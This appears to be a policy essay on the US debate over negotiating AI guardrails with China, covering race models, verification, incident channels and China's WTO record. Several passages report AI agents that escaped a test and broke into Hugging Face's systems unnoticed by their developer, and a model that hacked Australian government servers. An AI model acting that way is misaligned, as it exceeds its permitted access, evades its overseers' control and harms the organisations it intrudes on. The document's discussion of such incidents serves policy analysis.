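# The case against and the case for negotiating AI guardrails with China

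## The argument, the reply and who makes them

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and American politicians have argued since at least 2023 about whether the two governments should agree on guardrails, which are rules or practices meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Congress can write guardrails for American companies on its own, so the dispute is mostly about those the two governments would work out together. Opponents think such talks would give a rival an advantage. Supporters think two countries with powerful and not very reliable AI systems need a way to talk to each other, though many of them trust Beijing no more than the opponents do.

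The latest round of the dispute began in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software, and kept it from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point for restarting official talks. Mythos is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Chinese frontier models trail American ones, by a lag known as the capability gap. The gap may be short. In an analysis that Axios reported in May 2026, the Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind.

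Washington tries to maintain the gap with export controls, which are government limits on selling or giving access to technology, in this case mainly advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Distillation can narrow the gap. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar abilities at lower cost, without needing a copy of the stronger model. In April 2026, the White House accused China of distilling American models in "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios's *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*.

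American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports a first exchange by late September 2026. The Trivium China Podcast hosts, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, expected the new dialogue to start in November.

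### The case against negotiating

Opponents rarely set out the whole case at once. Put together from what they say, it looks like this:

1. A limit on American AI helps China.
2. China does not keep its technology commitments.
3. Beijing uses talks to gather information about the United States or to win relief from export controls.
4. The United States could not verify that China was complying.

Therefore the United States should not negotiate guardrails with China.

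President Trump has said that regulating AI could let China overtake America and that whichever country leads on AI "wins", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, gives a reason why even a short delay might matter in a letter published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). He writes that AI systems may at some point outperform people at AI research, that each such system would help build a stronger successor, and that America must reach that point before China. If Banks is right, a pause of a few months could set the United States back by much more than a few months.

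The premise is ambiguous, though, because the restraint could apply to one country or to both. Trump complains about rules for American companies. Such a rule is a unilateral concession, a restraint that burdens the side accepting it and that the rival does not match. A limit on both countries helps China only if China cheats or if the limit hinders the leader more than the follower.

So the argument depends on both premises, that China would cheat and that Washington couldn't check. Nobody would have to check if China reliably kept its word, and if Washington could check, it could sign an agreement with a government it distrusted and find out in time when that government broke it. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said in a television interview in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify." He contrasted AI with the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, where he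 thought checking was possible. But Banks, who cites Beijing's "long history of deception and non-compliance," says adversaries frequently violated nuclear agreements too, although those were easier to monitor.

The worry that Beijing exploits talks is a separate objection, because a government can exploit a meeting even if nobody promises anything. The strongest support for it in the public debate comes from Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council. According to Axios, she told reporters that China used the Biden-era meetings on AI safety primarily "to gather information about the United States" and often sent foreign ministry staff without technical knowledge of AI. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes the other part of the worry, that Beijing will use engagement as cover for protests about export controls,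 and concedes that "that may be true".

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, expects something worse: theft of intellectual property. Hart's account only partly supports that fear. Diplomats with no technical training can learn a good deal about American policy and anxieties, but they are poorly equipped to bring home the design of a model. Engineers would be better equipped, and Hart wants China to send them because their presence would show that the talks were serious. Anyone who wants useful talks has to accept some of this risk and control it through the agenda.

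This debate is not new to the Trump years. When President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to arrange meetings of AI experts, critics objected that China would not live up to any deal, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Biden argued, much as supporters of talks still do, that the two countries would go on competing but had to keep the competition from veering into "accidental conflict".

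### The reply

Their argument has fewer steps:

1. Some dangers from AI threaten both countries.
2. One of them is that a government misreads an AI incident, for instance by taking a malfunction for an attack.
3. Communication lowers that risk, even between governments that do not trust each other.

Therefore the two governments should have a way to communicate about AI.

In a letter of September 18, 2026 to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 29 House Democrats listed shared dangers: deadly pathogens designed with AI, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and models trained in one country and misused in another. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) includes an excerpt. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, also pointed to a common interest. He said in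 November 2026 that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions.

The danger of misreading became more concrete in July 2026, when some 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI did not know that its agents had got out until Hugging Face told it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). In a second letter, Banks stresses that several days passed before anyone identified the OpenAI model as responsible (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).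 If the agents had broken into a Chinese water authority, officials in Beijing would have spent those days deciding who had attacked them and why, with the evidence pointing to an American company, and nobody in Washington would have known enough to tell them it was an accident.

In a later case, news broke during Xi's visit to Washington in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Alpert argues in *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* that governments are used to asking which leader ordered a hostile act, but when an AI system carries it out, there may be no such leader. Australia, as an American ally, had good reason to accept an innocent explanation.

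It is less obvious that communication helps without trust. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats say that the two countries have "no reliable means to inform one another" of AI risks. That is a good reason to want a channel, but it doesn't show that one would work. A warning can still be useful when the receiving government distrusts the sender, because it can check the warning against its own network logs. A sender whose company has lost control of its AI agents also has a selfish reason to want to be believed.

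But China might not send the warning. On the Trivium China Podcast, Andrew Polk and Kendra Schaefer take Beijing's conduct over COVID-19 as a sign that it would close itself off after a major AI security incident in China instead of sharing what had happened. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that the Communist Party would certainly dislike an AI it could not control, but that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees an international problem that calls for negotiation, particularly while it thinks it is behind.

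### Domestic rules, dialogue, incident channel, agreement

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "negotiating", which covers things with very different risks, and the objections apply more strongly to some than to others. Domestic rules are guardrails that a government imposes on its own companies. A dialogue is a series of regular talks that bind neither side. An incident channel is an agreed line that one government can use to quickly warn or question the other about an AI-related incident. An agreement is a stated commitment by both governments to do or not do something, and a binding agreement has legal force.

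| | A limit helps China | China breaks commitments | Beijing exploits talks | Nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules | Applies if the rules slow American companies | Does not apply: China promises nothing | Does not apply: nobody meets | Does not apply |
| Dialogue | Applies only if talk leads on to limits | Hardly applies | Applies in full | Does not apply |
| Incident channel | Does not apply | Applies in part: a warning may be false or never come | Applies a little | Applies in part: a false warning takes time to expose |
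| Binding agreement | Applies if China cheats or the leader loses more | Applies in full | Applies during the bargaining | Applies in full |

The United States can adopt domestic rules without China's agreement. Banks, who wants to beat China, also asks in his letters which incidents AI companies should have to report to the US government and how officials could get information about models before release. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, told an audience on Capitol Hill in 2023 that whatever Xi promised Biden would not bind later presidents, so the United States needed its own law to keep a human in control of any nuclear launch. His bill with Representative Ted Lieu had the support of four House Republicans, The Washington Times reported.

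The complaint about exploitation is strongest against dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander try to address it by limiting what the talks cover. They want technical experts from both governments to compare methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The two sides would not trade concessions, an approach Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel". A Chinese delegate could still complain about chips but could not win concessions in these talks.

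The two sides would still share information, and whether that is a drawback depends on who learns more. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column that ran in The Korea Times, argues that the whole purpose of talking is for each side to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it. American officials do have something to learn. The column cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. But the United States is ahead, so a careless American delegate has more to give away than a Chinese one.

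Opponents can also object that dialogue is a first step toward a treaty. This objection has some merit, since MacCarthy and Schonander themselves say that red lines and release restrictions might enter the dialogue after a period of confidence-building. But a government that agrees to talks can still refuse a treaty if one is proposed.

An incident channel would require even less. Bessent suggested a notification mechanism for AI incidents after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in September 2026. The Greek site enikos.gr, relaying Politico in *17 Δημοκρατικοί γερουσιαστές πιέζουν τον Τραμπ για συμφωνία-ορόσημο με τον Σι*, distinguishes this from any agreement to limit development. The distinction matters for the case against, because a duty to tell Beijing that an American agent has escaped does not slow American laboratories. If Chinese officials fail to report their own incidents, the United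 States is roughly where it would be without the channel. False warnings are a more serious problem, since a government could use one to disguise a real attack, but that is a reason to treat messages with care and hardly a reason to reject the channel.

Some people use the word "channel" more broadly. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would also define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. Including red lines would make the mechanism partly an agreement, so the doubts about cheating and verification would apply again. MacCarthy and Schonander think the proposal is too ambitious for the next phase.

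Binding agreements face every objection, and their supporters know this. The 17 Democratic senators who called for a formal agreement in September 2026 asked for technological verification of its terms. Agreements without legal force can avoid most of the objections. In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In MacCarthy and Schonander's view, each government already wanted this for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to say so.

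Senator Jim Banks reaches nearly the same conclusion from the opposite starting position. He calls those who want a "grand bargain" with China naive, then offers the administration "a simple test" in the letter from his Senate office. If an AI policy would serve American security even if the United States adopted it alone and knew that China might cheat, it is worth asking China to reciprocate. A policy that passes is worth the burden on American developers whether or not China complies and whether or not anyone can tell, so three of the premises against negotiating no longer apply. The only one left is the risk that Beijing exploits the talks. The nuclear statement seems to pass. A mutual pause in frontier development would fail for anyone who believes, as Banks does, that America must reach self-improving AI first.

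### Who holds what

In May 2026, just after Trump's trip to Beijing, Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks and concluded that the debate "doesn't cut cleanly along partisan lines". Blumenthal, a Democrat, was the most hostile. He allowed that there was always a possibility but said "I don't see the path right now", and he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was "not opposed" but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was the most supportive. He backed the administration's approach and was the only one of the three to mention an agreement as a goal, saying he hoped for "some kind of international agreement".

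Among Republicans, Lankford favors talks that produce results, and Banks favors narrow talks that pass his test. The administration is also divided. Bessent has promoted the dialogue as a way to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors" such as terrorists and criminals. A week before the September summit, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team still disagreed over whether to negotiate with China at all, and that top officials doubted whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. David Sacks warned against a slowdown that would "hand the whole ball game to China". He objects to a limit on development and would not necessarily object to a hotline.

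Democrats have organized more openly in favor. In the House letter, members ask for a sustained dialogue and a standing crisis channel, which are among the least demanding kinds of contact, and also for shared standards and red lines, which come closer to an agreement. The senators go further. They want "guardrails and global standards" for developing, testing and using frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*), and they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). Walkinshaw wants the dialogue to be "permanent, serious" (DiMolfetta and Robles, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, 2026).

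All the signatories of both letters are Democrats. Views on a formal agreement to restrain frontier AI have a partisan tilt, at least among those who have signed something, but views on whether to talk are much less partisan.

Some commentators would settle for less than either letter. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible and is not needed yet. She said Trump and Xi could instead acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give their officials political room to work. Wagman (2026) is more ambitious. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she says could work without trust. Unlike Sacks's proposal, hers includes a restraint, so it has to answer the objection about checking.

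Export controls make the sides even harder to separate, because people who want to keep chips from China can hold almost any view on talks. The AI OVERWATCH Act, Banks's bill to restrict sales of advanced AI chips, has three Democratic cosponsors (Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen) and two Republican ones (Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts), according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants both tighter controls and narrow safety talks.

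The leading American companies combine the two as well. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place", a short statement of the premise that limits help China. In an essay days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for keeping advanced chips from China and also written that slowing AI down worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

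## When a safety commitment is a concession to a rival

The first premise of the case against negotiating is that a limit on American AI helps China, and people usually express it by talking about a race. On September 13, 2026, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry needed stricter regulation or a slower pace. He said that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He allowed that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology, but put keeping the lead first. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more direct, saying that "China will overlap" the United States if Washington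 starts to regulate AI development, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026).

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise talks about the same race, but he thinks the right federal rules would help America win it. In March 2026 he, Johnson and three committee chairmen said that Congress "must take action" to beat China, by which they meant passing one national framework for AI. They promised companies "much-needed certainty" and families some protections in their statement, which appears in EIN Presswire's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*.

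By November Trump had also become somewhat more open to guardrails. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 20, after returning from a meeting with Xi in China, he announced that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

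One claim is that winning matters so much that a country should not slow down for safety while its rival keeps going. A separate claim is that safety rules do slow a country down. A small game-theoretic model is enough to test the first claim.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two countries are developing advanced AI, and each chooses to go Safe or Fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one goes Fast, it has an 80% chance of winning.

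Going Fast also makes a catastrophe more likely. Call its probability *q*. It is 2% if both go Safe, 20% if one goes Fast and 30% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs each country a further amount *L*, whoever caused it. Each country's expected payoff is then

(1 − *q*) × (chance of winning) × 100 − *q* × *L*

A country that goes Fast alone, for example, avoids catastrophe 80% of the time and wins 80% of those times, which is worth 64. If *L* is 50, it loses 20% of 50, or 10, and is left with 54. Here are the payoffs for three values of *L*:

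| | *L* = 50 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe, each gets | 48 | 47 | 44 |
| One Fast, the Fast side gets | 54 | 44 | 14 |
| One Fast, the Safe side gets | 6 | −4 | −34 |
| Both Fast, each gets | 20 | 5 | −40 |

At *L* = 50 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by going Fast, whether its rival goes Safe (54 against 48) or Fast (20 against 6). Both therefore go Fast and get 20 each, though they would get 48 each if both went Safe. This is the situation that opponents of negotiating describe. A country that restrains itself alone drops from 20 to 6, and even if its rival has promised to go Safe, a country does better by breaking its own promise.

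At *L* = 100 it becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other and otherwise prefers to race. Safe is now the best reply to Safe (a payoff of 47, against 44 for Fast), but Fast is still the best reply to Fast (5, against −4 for Safe). At these payoffs, Safe has the higher expected payoff if a country thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to choose Safe. If *L* rises to 150, that threshold falls to 25%.

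At *L* = 250, Safe is best whatever the rival does. Racing and going Safe both turn out very badly against a reckless rival, but Safe is slightly better (−34 versus −40) because it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%.

Safe becomes the best reply to Safe when 49 − 0.02*L* exceeds 64 − 0.2*L*, which happens when *L* is above about 83. It becomes the best reply to Fast when 16 − 0.2*L* exceeds 35 − 0.3*L*, which happens when *L* is above 190. Different starting numbers would change both thresholds.

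If America switches from Fast to Safe while China stays Fast, China gains at every value of *L*. At *L* = 250, for example, China's payoff rises from −40 to 14. An opponent of negotiating could therefore fairly say that a one-sided limit helps China in this example. But at *L* = 250 America's payoff also rises, by 6. The case against negotiating requires that the limit hurt America, which it does only when *L* is below 190.

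The premise is much weaker for a limit that binds both countries. Moving together from Fast to Safe benefits each of them at every value of *L*, even zero, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. An American might object that the United States is ahead and so has more to lose from a truce than a country with even odds. Suppose, then, that America would win 80% of the time in an all-out race and that a mutual limit would wipe out its whole advantage. It would still prefer the limit for any *L* above 25. (Whether China would keep to the limit is another matter, and at *L* = 50 it would have every reason not to.)

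If there is no danger (*q* = 0), the case for restraint disappears. A country that goes Safe alone falls from 50 to 20. Under a mutual limit, an evenly matched pair gains nothing and a leader loses whatever advantage it gives up. Trump seemed to hold something like this view in September, when he said of AI taking over the world that "the whole thing is a hoax", a remark cited in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In November he said of superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, that the "problem is, it may be too super". Those two beliefs call for different policies even if his opinion of China stayed the same.

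"Whoever wins AI wins" is also a belief about the payoffs. Only the ratio of *L* to the prize matters here, so believing the prize is enormous amounts to choosing a small *L*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this position. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe far more than its advocates admit, including through nuclear instability, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take a similar view and use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. They think the real world is closer to the right-hand column in the example.

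The two governments may disagree about which column they are in. If Washington's *L* is 50 and Beijing's is 100, Washington goes Fast whatever Beijing does, Beijing goes Fast in reply, and they end up with 20 and 5 instead of 48 and 47. If Beijing's *L* were 250, it would go Safe even though Washington was going Fast. A Chinese commitment would then be a real concession, and Beijing would make it anyway. The same would be true of an American commitment if the roles were reversed.

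Because so much depends on these beliefs, evidence about the danger could change the strategic situation more than any promise could. But each government has a motive to exaggerate the danger to slow the other down. Trump has suggested that people who warn about AI are helping those who want to stop it, possibly including China. Evidence that a government gathers from its own companies' accidents is harder to dismiss this way.

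### What rivals know about each other

In the example, each country has only two options and no country starts ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model without those restrictions. Any number of teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

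The model also has a number, called enmity, for how much the teams dislike each other. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes the resulting dynamic, in which a team has a reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning, and its competitors then have a reason to cut theirs too.

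Suppose everyone can see everyone's ability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d* and has safety *s*, and the enmity between them is *e*. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, and it values that outcome at just under *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, the leader wins with safety *s*, which the runner-up values at (1 − *e*) × *s*. The runner-up stays behind as long as (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − *d*, which is true when *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

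With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2 and disaster is 80% likely. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be perfectly safe. This is a reason to care about general relations between Washington and Beijing as well as the terms of any AI deal.

Extra teams tend to make a race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. If teams' abilities fall at random along a range, the leader's average lead over the second-best team is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. A deal between two governments therefore removes much of the competitive pressure only if each can restrain the companies racing inside its borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run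 by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other, a finding that is awkward for supporters of talks. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and abilities anywhere from 0 to 4, so skill counts for more than cutting corners. If neither team knows even its own ability, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 8%. If each also knows its rival's, the chance rises to about 23%. A strong team that doesn't know its rival's ability assumes that it is probably well ahead and takes care. If it learns that the rival is equally strong, it cuts safety almost to nothing.

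This doesn't always happen. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can relax, and the same arithmetic shows that seeing the rival can lower the average risk when the range of abilities is narrower and there is less enmity. Still, the result counts against some kinds of transparency. If American and Chinese officials compared how close their laboratories were to the next breakthrough, both sides could start to hurry. Discussing how to test a model for dangerous abilities would reveal much less about who is winning. But secrecy also does harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to have a serious public debate about the dangers.

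The model also supports negotiating while ahead, because the larger the lead, the more safety the leader can take on without falling behind. Bessent said something close to this in May 2026, Axios reported. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. In September Trump drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He may have meant sharing technology, in which case the two men don't really disagree. If he meant any joint limit, the model supports Bessent's position, because a leader who waits until the runner-up has caught up has no safety margin left to offer.

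### The security dilemma

So far both sides have wanted the prize, but the political scientist Robert Jervis described how rivals can end up in an arms race even if both want only to be safe. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, he defined the dilemma this way: many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. When those states respond, the first state feels threatened in turn.

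Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress is plainly defensive, so building one doesn't much alarm a neighbor. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and defensive measures look the same as offensive ones. A state that wants only to protect itself then has to behave like an aggressor.

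Frontier AI does badly on the second point. A model that finds unknown flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an intelligence service break in, and outsiders cannot tell which use its owner intends. It is less clear whether attackers have the advantage, since defenders can run the same models on their own code but need time to make repairs. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the resulting spiral. American officials restricted access to advanced American models partly because they suspected that Chinese entities would use them against US infrastructure. China's leaders fear the same of the United States and are moving toward restricting their own most capable models to approved users.

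Race rhetoric is riskier than it sounds in Washington. An American who says the United States must reach superintelligence before China may be thinking only of defense, but a Chinese official who hears this has to consider what the United States would do to China after winning. The obvious response is to speed up China's own AI development.

Jervis's argument about the security dilemma applies to states that want security. A state that wants to dominate will take advantage of a rival's restraint, so the argument does not prove that restraint is safe. It does show that racing is not evidence of bad intentions, because in his worst case frightened states and greedy ones act alike. It also gives a reason to prefer safety measures that look defensive to a rival.

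### How far ahead the United States is

How much harm a delay would do depends on the size of the lead, and public estimates vary widely. In May 2026 the Commerce Department estimated the lead at about eight months, based on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In September Trump claimed it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people, whom he didn't name, say two years. The Commerce estimate deserves more weight because it comes from an analysis of a particular model, though it depends on the quality of the tests and is now several months old.

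Some of the difference may come from which models people count. A comparison of released models leaves out any model an American company is holding back, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. Someone who counts unreleased models on the American side but only public ones on the Chinese side will estimate a longer American lead.

A short lead makes each lost month matter more, which supports Trump's worry. But it also means American rules protect Americans for less time. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, a dangerous ability that American companies agree to keep under control could appear in a Chinese model eight months later, perhaps with no controls. As the gap shrinks, one-sided limits look worse, and joint limits become more valuable if China would keep to them.

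### Do safety rules slow a country down?

In most formal models of the race, safe development is assumed to be slower. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over a number of development rounds in which the safe procedure costs more and takes longer. But in that model the risk of disaster falls only on whoever skips the safe procedure, so a careful country would have much less reason to worry about what its rival does. In the worked example above, the disadvantage of safety comes from a single number, the drop in a lone Safe country's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. If the true drop were small, most of the argument about concessions would no longer hold.

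China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022, and in 2023 it added rules on synthetic media and public generative AI services. Trump's claim to Fox News in September that China has no guardrails and that "President Xi is the guardrail", reported in Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*, is therefore wrong about Chinese law. MacCarthy notes that China already reviews AI systems before deployment to control the content they generate, and that it could easily adapt this review to safety.

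Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment cites China's years of binding rules to counter the claim that regulation means losing. Chinese companies had to satisfy regulators the whole time, and they are still close enough behind to worry Washington. This is a good argument against the strong form of the claim, made by Speaker Johnson, that America falls behind once the government begins to regulate.

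Chinese developers' progress under domestic rules is weaker evidence against more careful versions of the concession argument. Nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the rules, and they may have kept up for other reasons, such as distillation. The rules also largely concern content, and checking a chatbot's political answers differs from checking whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, though for the race a rule's purpose matters less than the time it takes up. And the 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, so a laboratory can develop a model internally before it has to comply with them.

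A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework that lets the US government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). If a company used the full 30 days, the launch would slip by about an eighth of an eight-month lead, or an eighteenth of the longer lead that Trump claims. Its engineers could work on the next model in the meantime, so the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A cap on training, by contrast, would hold up the next model too. And if Senator Banks is right that AI systems will soon speed up AI research, delaying even the internal use of a model could significantly reduce the lead.

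Badly designed rules can hurt. On June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand later wrote that without consistent policy, customers would have an incentive to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the senators exaggerate the role of policy. He told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, although he agrees that unpredictable rules make the problem worse. On either account, the harm comes from sudden orders that nobody can plan for, which is close to Scalise's complaint about the lack of certainty.

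The companies' own behavior suggests that some safety rules do little to hurt their ability to compete. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed an Illinois bill that would require AI developers to produce safety reports, according to Axios. California and New York have comparable laws. The industry's complaint had been that state laws conflicted. The companies' support isn't conclusive evidence, since a large company may welcome paperwork that a smaller competitor can't afford. But it's hard to believe that either company would support a bill it expected to let China win the AI race.

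A domestic rule can also apply to Chinese products. MacCarthy proposes testing every model offered in the United States for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Chinese developers often publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. The sites and cloud providers that distribute these models would have to make sure the models had passed the tests. American companies and their Chinese competitors would then face the same tests in the United States, but not in the rest of the world. This addresses the fear of losing customers, but it would not affect the pace of research inside China.

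### Measures that protect whoever adopts them

Some safety measures help the country that adopts them compete in the AI race. The clearest case is securing model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the research or the training. If a Chinese intelligence service stole the weights of the best American model, the American lead would shrink from eight months to nearly nothing overnight. Guarding the weights is a safety measure because it also keeps the model away from criminals and terrorists, but nobody would call it a concession to Beijing.

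Security slows engineers down when they need permission to access a model or have to work on an isolated network, and it does little to stop distillation. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much slowdown is worth accepting. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20% while the rival goes on racing. At *L* = 0, a country comes out ahead as long as its chance of winning falls from 50% to no lower than about 44%. At *L* = 100, it could accept a chance as low as 31%. Weight security should do better than such a measure, since preventing theft may well raise the country's chance of winning.

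Closer monitoring of AI agents during tests probably belongs in the same group. The company whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July had lost control of its systems, and no developer gains a useful advantage from not knowing what its agents are doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the general point in a September post quoted in Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

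These measures also do well by Jervis's standard. Better locks on an American data center don't give the United States any new way to attack China, and Chinese officials can see that. The same goes for an American rule that companies report their accidents to Washington.

Other measures would slow down the country that adopted them and leave its rival free to catch up. These include a ceiling on the size of training runs, a pause in frontier development, and a long wait before a company may use a new model in its own research. A government that puts *L* above 190 might accept one of these alone. For a less worried government, it makes sense only if the rival does the same, and at values below 83 the rival would be tempted to cheat. An American negotiator offering such a limit would have to judge how likely China was to keep its side, and the best evidence available is how China has treated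 the technology agreements it has already signed.

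## China's record on intellectual property and technology agreements

Critics of talks with China often start with stolen technology. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opened an April 2026 Senate hearing on the subject by warning about Chinese theft of intellectual property, which by one estimate costs the United States $400 billion to $600 billion a year. The claim that matters for negotiating, however, is that China does not keep its commitments, and theft doesn't always violate one. Testing that claim requires comparing what Beijing promised each time with what it then did.

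### World Trade Organization rules

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it accepted the organization's agreement on intellectual property, which sets minimum standards for protecting patents, copyrights, trademarks and trade secrets. It also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest.

The United States took China to a WTO panel in 2007 and won part of its case. The panel ruled in 2009 that China broke the rules by denying copyright to works its censors had not approved, and by letting customs officers auction seized counterfeits after merely removing the fake trademark. But it rejected the complaint that probably mattered most to American companies, which was that China prosecuted pirates only if they dealt in more than a certain quantity or value of goods. The panel found that Washington had not shown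 these thresholds to be too high. China amended its copyright law and customs rules in 2010.

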